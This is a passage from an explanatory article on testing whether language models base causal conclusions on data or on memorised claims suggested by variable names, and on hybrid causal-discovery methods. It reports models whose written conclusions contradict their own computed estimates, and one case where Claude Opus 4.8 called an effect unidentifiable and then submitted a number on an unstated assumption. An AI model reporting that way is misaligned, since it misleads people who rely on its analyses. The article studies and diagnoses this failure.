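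None of the new names were chosen to contradict the data. The checks required each story to fit the graph, so all four were plausible accounts of the same arrows, and none used placeholders. The checks did not compare the sign of an effect in the story with its sign in the table, so a story could accidentally say "raises" where the simulated effect was negative. The results do not report such cases separately. The test therefore shows that models mostly keep their answers stable across plausible names, which is easier than following the data when the names suggest the opposite. It also marks only answer files, not written reports, so a model would lose no marks if it computed the right estimate but repeated the familiar claim in its summary.

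### Checking an analysis for mimicry

Anyone with a data file can run a stricter test. The model should analyse the file with its original variable names, with placeholders, and with names that contradict the data, repeating each version several times and starting a new conversation for every run. Every version of the prompt must give the same causal information, such as which columns contain data recorded before the treatment began.

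With a published dataset, it is often easier to change the numbers than the names. In Card's data, the expected effect of a year of schooling on the logarithm of wages is 0.132, with a standard error of 0.049. If the tester subtracts 0.3 times each person's years of schooling from their log wage, the same method gives

$$0.132 - 0.3 = -0.168$$

with the same standard error. This holds exactly for ordinary regression and for Card's method, which used living near a college as an instrument. A model that still reports 0.132 has recalled the published result. One that computes −0.168 and then writes that schooling raises earnings in these data has used them and ignored the outcome.

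The tester then translates the placeholders back and compares the scripts, looking for changes in the method, the rows left out, the coding of the variables and the adjustment set. A simple measure of overlap between two adjustment sets is the number of columns they share divided by the number that appear in either. If a model adjusts for age, sex and income under the original names but only for age and sex under placeholders, the overlap is 2/3. Repeated runs with the same names will also differ somewhat, so the tester should compare the overlap between versions with the overlap within each version. Since more than one adjustment set can be valid, the tester should check any difference against the graph before treating it as an error.

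A column with a misleading name tests the choice of controls more directly. People usually think of blood pressure as something that smoking affects. The tester could add a column called "blood pressure" and state in the prompt that doctors measured it before anyone took up smoking, and that it influenced both who started and who later died. The model should then adjust for it. If the model adjusts for the column when it is called X4 but not when it is called "blood pressure", with the same description both times, it has relied on the usual role of blood pressure instead of the one stated in the prompt.

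Finally, the tester runs the script again and compares its output with the written conclusion. For the invented smoking table, the main possibilities are:

| What the script does | Output | Written conclusion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts for age | −7 points | Smoking lowered mortality by 7 points | The model followed the data |
| Adjusts for age | −7 points | Smoking raised mortality | Mimicry in the conclusion |
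| Makes no adjustment | −22 points | Smoking lowered mortality by 22 points | The model took association for causation |
| Swaps the codes for "died", then adjusts for age | +7 points | Smoking raised mortality by 7 points | Mimicry in preparing the data, if the swap disappears with placeholders |

A model's reasoning can differ from its script, so it helps to read both. On one of the *CausalDS* tasks with an instrument, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that the average effect was not identifiable without further assumptions. It then assumed, based on a regression it had run, that the effect was the same for everyone, and submitted a number.

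## Making answers depend on the data

Three methods have each helped some models: giving worked examples in the prompt, writing out the causal graph first, and running code. With all three, though, the model can still draw a conclusion that isn't based on the data. Stronger remedies either retrain the model or use a statistical procedure for part of the decision.

### Fine-tuning on an algorithm's results

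Cai and colleagues retrained Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, to identify which of two variables causes the other. Each training example included the variables' names and definitions, numerical results from LiNGAM, and four rules for interpreting those results. Under these rules, if the error left over from LiNGAM's fitted line is unrelated to the predictor in only one direction, that direction is the causal one. If the error is unrelated in both directions, the model should answer that there is no causal relation. If it is related in both, the model should fall back on its own knowledge.

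Every pair of variables appeared in all four situations, so the same names came once with results for X → Y and once with results for Y → X. The names could not predict the direction, and the model had to read the results. Cai and colleagues trained it on 1,200 examples from 300 pairs and tested it on 424 examples from 106 other pairs:

| Model | Fall back on knowledge | No relation | X causes Y | Y causes X | Overall |
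|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 38% | 94% | 92% | 77% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B after training | 58% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 100% | 98% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 98% | 87% | 75% | 82% |

Cai and colleagues attribute GPT-4's 44% to the model relying more on its own knowledge when the results were counter-intuitive. A tendency to treat the first variable as the cause could also have contributed.

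The retrained model learned to read the result of an algorithm, LiNGAM, rather than to analyse data. LiNGAM's output was in the prompt and also supplied the answer key. The model also learned a mistake in the rules. When the noise is Gaussian, the error is unrelated to the presumed cause in both directions, so the model would report no causal relation even where one exists.

The skill is still useful because a model whose script prints −7 for the smoking table has to report that number, whatever the column names suggest. The training rewards this. It took 33 minutes on one cloud machine and left the model's accuracy on three other causal tasks unchanged. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that favoring the numbers over the model's knowledge can backfire when the sample is small or data are missing, because that knowledge may then be more reliable.

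### Training on interventions

Another idea is to train models on the results of interventions, which contain causal information that observational data lack. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested this idea in simulated worlds with a Simpson's paradox, where the raw association and the effect of an intervention have opposite signs. When a larger share of the samples in its initial training were interventional, the model predicted larger effects, but it still copied their sign from the observational data in the prompt.

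The evidence in the prompt mattered more. After the same training, the model systematically reversed the sign in 29 of 50 worlds when given only observational evidence, and in 19 when given a mix of observational and interventional evidence. With only interventional evidence, it got the sign right in 41 worlds, and reversals were no more common than measurement noise would produce. All 11 strong reversals that Xun could measure recurred in a second training run.

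The error here is mistaking association for causation, like answering −22 for the smoking table, so the experiment provides little evidence about memorised claims. It does suggest that someone with both experimental and observational results should give the model the experimental ones separately.

### Letting a score accept or reject each change

A system can let a language model propose causal claims and use a statistical test to decide which to accept, without retraining the model. In *CauScientist*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a system for causal discovery. It starts with two candidate graphs, one from a standard algorithm that uses only the data and one from a language model that uses only the variable names and descriptions. It keeps the graph that scores better on the data.

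The system then shows the language model the current graph, and the model proposes adding, deleting or reversing one arrow. A program rejects invalid proposals, such as those that create a loop. It scores the rest and accepts a change only if the score improves. The system shows the model a list of rejected proposals in the next round and clears the list after each accepted change. The search ends after as many rounds as there are variables, or after five proposals in a row fail to improve the score.

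The score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower is better:

$$\text{BIC} = -2 \ln(\text{likelihood}) + k \ln N$$

The likelihood measures how well the graph fits the data, k is the number of parameters the graph needs, and N is the number of records. With 5,000 records, ln N is about 8.5. Giving a yes-or-no variable a second yes-or-no cause raises its parameters from two to four, so the new arrow has to lower the first term by more than 17. The graph therefore includes a familiar causal claim only if the claim helps explain the data.

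The data in these tests included interventions on every variable in turn, which help identify causal direction and would be missing from a purely observational table. For the 100 days of rain and wet pavements, the graphs rain → wet and wet → rain both score 201.0, because each has three parameters and they have the same likelihood. Suppose someone hoses the pavement on 100 further days, and it rains on 30 of them as usual. The score leaves out whether the pavement was wet on those days, since the hosing determined that, but it still counts whether it rained. The graph rain → wet now scores 325 and wet → rain scores 351, because wetting the pavement did not make rain more likely.

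Peng and colleagues tested the system on well-known networks. These are the average numbers of corrections needed to reach the true graph, with Qwen3-32B as the language model and two alternative algorithms, AVICI and FCI:

| Network | Model alone | AVICI alone | AVICI with model | FCI alone | FCI with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer (5 variables) | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 1.2 |
| Asia (8) | 1.4 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
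| Alarm (37) | 61.8 | 19.4 | 17.8 | 30.0 | 31.2 |

On Alarm, combining the language model with AVICI worked far better than using the language model alone, but only slightly better than using AVICI alone. Adding the language model to FCI made the graph slightly worse. On the two small networks, the language model hardly needed data.

The paper's largest reported gain, 53.8 points of F1 with FCI on the Cancer network, is misleading. FCI found all four true arrows there with a precision of 20%, so it proposed 20 arrows. That is every possible arrow among five variables, counting both directions for each pair, so the baseline was not a usable graph.

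The checks were still necessary. Only 31% of Qwen3-32B's proposals improved the score, and 40% could be ruled out as invalid without checking the data. In one run on Asia, the model kept proposing plausible arrows after the graph was nearly perfect, and the scoring step rejected them. But no test used variable names that contradicted the data, which would have shown directly whether the score stops mimicry.

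### Deciding how far to trust the model

CauScientist never counts the model's answers as evidence, but two other systems do, after estimating how reliable the model is. One of them, *CauTion* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), first runs three causal discovery algorithms and accepts their answer for any pair of variables on which all three agree. On Win95pts, a network of 76 variables, the algorithms agreed on 96.6% of the 2,850 pairs and were correct on 99.6% of those, which left about 97 pairs in dispute. Most pairs in such a network have no direct link, which makes high agreement and accuracy easier to reach.

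The system then tests the language model on 30 of the agreed pairs, treating the algorithms' answers as correct. It estimates the algorithms' accuracy by comparing each one with the others. The weight on the model's vote is

$$\alpha = \frac{(a_{\text{model}} - 0.5)^3}{(a_{\text{model}} - 0.5)^3 + (a_{\text{algorithms}} - 0.5)^3}$$

where a is accuracy and 0.5 is chance. There is one weight for whether a link exists and another for its direction. If the model scores 70% and the algorithms 80%, α is 0.23. The model could then change the result only if the algorithms were almost evenly split, and a two-to-one vote among equally accurate algorithms would stand without anyone asking the model. If the model scores 90%, α is 0.70. Whenever α is above 0.5, the model's answer settles every disputed pair, unless it contradicts itself when the system asks about the direction twice.

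A small difference in measured accuracy can therefore settle every disputed pair in favor of the variable names. Thirty pairs are too few to measure such a difference reliably, because a measured accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The method also assumes that the model is as accurate on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. Even so, its graph for Win95pts needed 28 corrections, compared with 69 for the next-best method that used a language model.

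*PRCD-MAP* (Shan and Zhou, 2026) uses data recorded over time and sets a separate level of trust for each arrow. The method starts with a probability for every possible arrow, which may come from a language model, and multiplies its log-odds by a trust value τ. A probability of 90% stays at 90% if τ is 1, falls to 75% if τ is 0.5, and falls to 50% if τ is 0. The adjusted probability then determines how heavily the method penalises that arrow. The penalty is multiplied by 0.6 at 90%, by 0.75 at 75% and by 1 at 50%, where the language model's estimate has no effect.

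The method learns τ, the trust placed in the language model, from the data, raising it where the data support the model's claims about neighbouring arrows and lowering it where they contradict them. Shan and Zhou proved that τ falls to its minimum if the model's probabilities are no better than chance, given enough data and some regularity conditions. They measured accuracy by how well the method ranks true arrows above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Using a language model's probabilities raised this score by 0.067 on air-quality data and 0.089 on medical data. On traffic data with anonymous variables, the method lowered τ.

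The initial trust level depends on how well the model's probabilities match the strengths of the raw correlations. Correlations have no direction, so a model that reverses a causal arrow can start with as much trust as one that gets it right.

### The CausalGuard placeholder test

*CausalGuard* estimates effects instead of stopping at a graph. It asks a language model how likely each arrow is, samples five graphs from those probabilities, and removes arrows that independence tests do not support. It then weights the graphs by how well they fit the data and by the model's probabilities. Finally, it works out which variables to adjust for in each graph and combines the resulting effect estimates into an interval.

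The placeholder test used 672 records from IHDP, a benchmark about an infant health programme, and replaced the 25 covariate names with V1 to V25. The average interval width was 11.807 and the typical error was 0.903 with either the real names or the placeholders. Reversing every probability, so that likely arrows became unlikely, also left both figures almost unchanged.

This is what a method that follows the data should do, but the names could have had little effect in this test. Even with real names, the standard deviation of the model's probabilities was only 0.036, so the model had rated nearly all arrows as about equally likely. The method also assumes by default that every covariate came before the treatment, which rules out many bad adjustments. Two standard discovery algorithms that were not given the names led to an error of 0.904.

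The language model's probabilities had more effect in a simulation with fewer records and deliberately ambiguous variables. With 100 records, the intervals averaged 23.6 wide with those probabilities and 14.6 wide when every arrow had a probability of 50%. The name gap in such a system can therefore be zero on one dataset and large on another.

These remedies also differ in what they cost and in where the names can still decide the answer:

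| Remedy | Where names can still decide | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues' fine-tuning | Pairs for which LiNGAM gives no direction | 1,200 examples and 33 minutes of training |
| CauScientist | The starting graph, and directions that the score cannot settle | Up to one round per variable, with a new score for each valid proposal |
| CauTion | All disputed pairs, if the model tests as more accurate than the algorithms | Three algorithms, 30 trial pairs, and questions about disputed pairs |
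| PRCD-MAP | Arrows about which the data say little | 1.7 seconds for 100 variables, once the probabilities are available |
| CausalGuard | Small samples with ambiguous variables | 3 to 22 seconds on one graphics processor |

### What a statistical check cannot correct

A score cannot distinguish between graphs that fit the data equally well. In observational data, reversing the arrow between rain and wet pavement leaves the BIC unchanged. CauScientist accepts only changes that improve the score, so it keeps the direction in the starting graph. If the language model supplied that graph, the direction came from the variable names, not the data.

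Small samples cause a different error, in which selecting by BIC omits a true arrow. In the invented smoking table, which has 1,000 people, adding an arrow from smoking to death alongside the one from age lowers the first term of the BIC by 8.1. The two extra parameters add a penalty of 13.8, so the arrow is left out and the estimated effect becomes zero instead of −7 points. With ten times as many people, the first term falls by 81 and the added penalty is 18.4, so the arrow stays.

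Even then, the score shows only that smoking affects mortality in this population. A model that proposed the arrow because it had read that smoking kills would pass the check, even though smoking lowers mortality in the table. Finding the sign of the effect requires a separate estimate.

Unmeasured confounders cause the opposite error to small samples by adding false arrows to the graph. If we delete the age column from the version of the table in which smoking makes no difference within either age group, only the raw difference of −16 points remains. An arrow from smoking to death then improves the fit by 33.7, more than the 6.9 penalty for adding it, so the best-scoring graph includes an effect that does not exist. CausalGuard assumes that there are no unmeasured confounders. It guarantees how often its intervals contain a quantity calculated from the chosen graphs, which can differ from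 the true effect if all those graphs are wrong.

In this last case, a language model's background knowledge could help, because it might reveal that age is missing. No score calculated from the remaining columns would show that.

### Whether the model should take part in causal decisions

In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (June 2025), Wu and colleagues argue that a language model should not be used to decide whether a causal graph has an arrow between two variables or which way the arrow points. They also rule out indirect influence, such as adding the model's output to a statistical score. They accept using the model to help an algorithm search for good graphs, as long as the choice between those graphs is based on the data.

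One of their objections is mathematical. Many combined methods add a term for the model's opinion to a score such as BIC, and Wu and colleagues say that the two are on different scales, so either can swamp the other. This is a fair criticism of methods that turn the model's answers into arbitrary rewards. It does not apply to adding as such, because Bayes' rule in logarithms is a sum:

$$\log P(\text{graph} \mid \text{data}) = \log P(\text{data} \mid \text{graph}) + \log P(\text{graph}) + \text{constant}$$

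BIC divided by −2 approximates the log marginal likelihood, the part of the score that depends on the data. *CausalGuard* adds the logarithms of the language model's probabilities to this and never lets a probability reach 0 or 1. This limits the model's influence, while the evidence from the data can keep growing as records are added. But the limit doesn't make the probabilities accurate, and when there are few records, a confident mistake by the model can still decide the result.

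Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 by giving it background information on 14 networks, using either carefully edited text that often stated the causal links outright or ordinary text from sources such as Wikipedia. They then added GPT-4's causal claims to a standard score as soft constraints, which the data could in principle overrule. The score rejected few of the false claims with either kind of text. The edited text led to fewer errors only because GPT-4 made fewer false claims from it. Wu and colleagues conclude that some published successes come from researchers putting the answers into the prompt.

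Supporters of combined methods can reply that the newer systems do not assume the model is reliable. CauScientist uses the score to reject the model's proposals, CauTion tests the model before counting its vote, and PRCD-MAP gives the model less weight when the data conflict with its answers. Supporters also point out that algorithms make mistakes and leave some causal directions undetermined. The gains on air-quality and medical data are good evidence for this side, because Shan and Zhou compared the same method with and without the model's probabilities. CauTion's 28 corrections against 69 are weaker evidence, because the rival method also used a language model.

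Wu and colleagues' strongest answer is that benchmarks should test causal relations that are genuinely unknown. CauScientist was tested on four networks, Cancer, Asia, Child and Alarm, and language models have partly or fully reproduced each of them from memory. Good results on these networks therefore do not show how much the model would contribute on a new problem.

Their own alternative does not fit their rule as easily as they suggest. A language model guides an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters and recombines graphs and keeps those with the best scores. On ten networks with 1,000 records each, GPT-4 guided the search better than conventional random changes did, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 only roughly matched them. But before the search begins, the model also removes pairs of variables that it rates as very unlikely to be causally related. The search never considers arrows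 between those pairs, so the model's output alone rules them out and the data cannot restore them.

CauScientist comes close to obeying the rule, because it accepts a change only when the score supports it. The main disagreement is about cases that the data cannot settle. Wu and colleagues are right that if the question is what a particular table shows, the answer should leave the direction open rather than rely on the model's suggestion. But that suggestion can be legitimate evidence if the question is about the world. A combined system could serve both purposes by labelling each arrow as coming from the data, the model or both. Rerunning it with placeholder names would help to check the labels.
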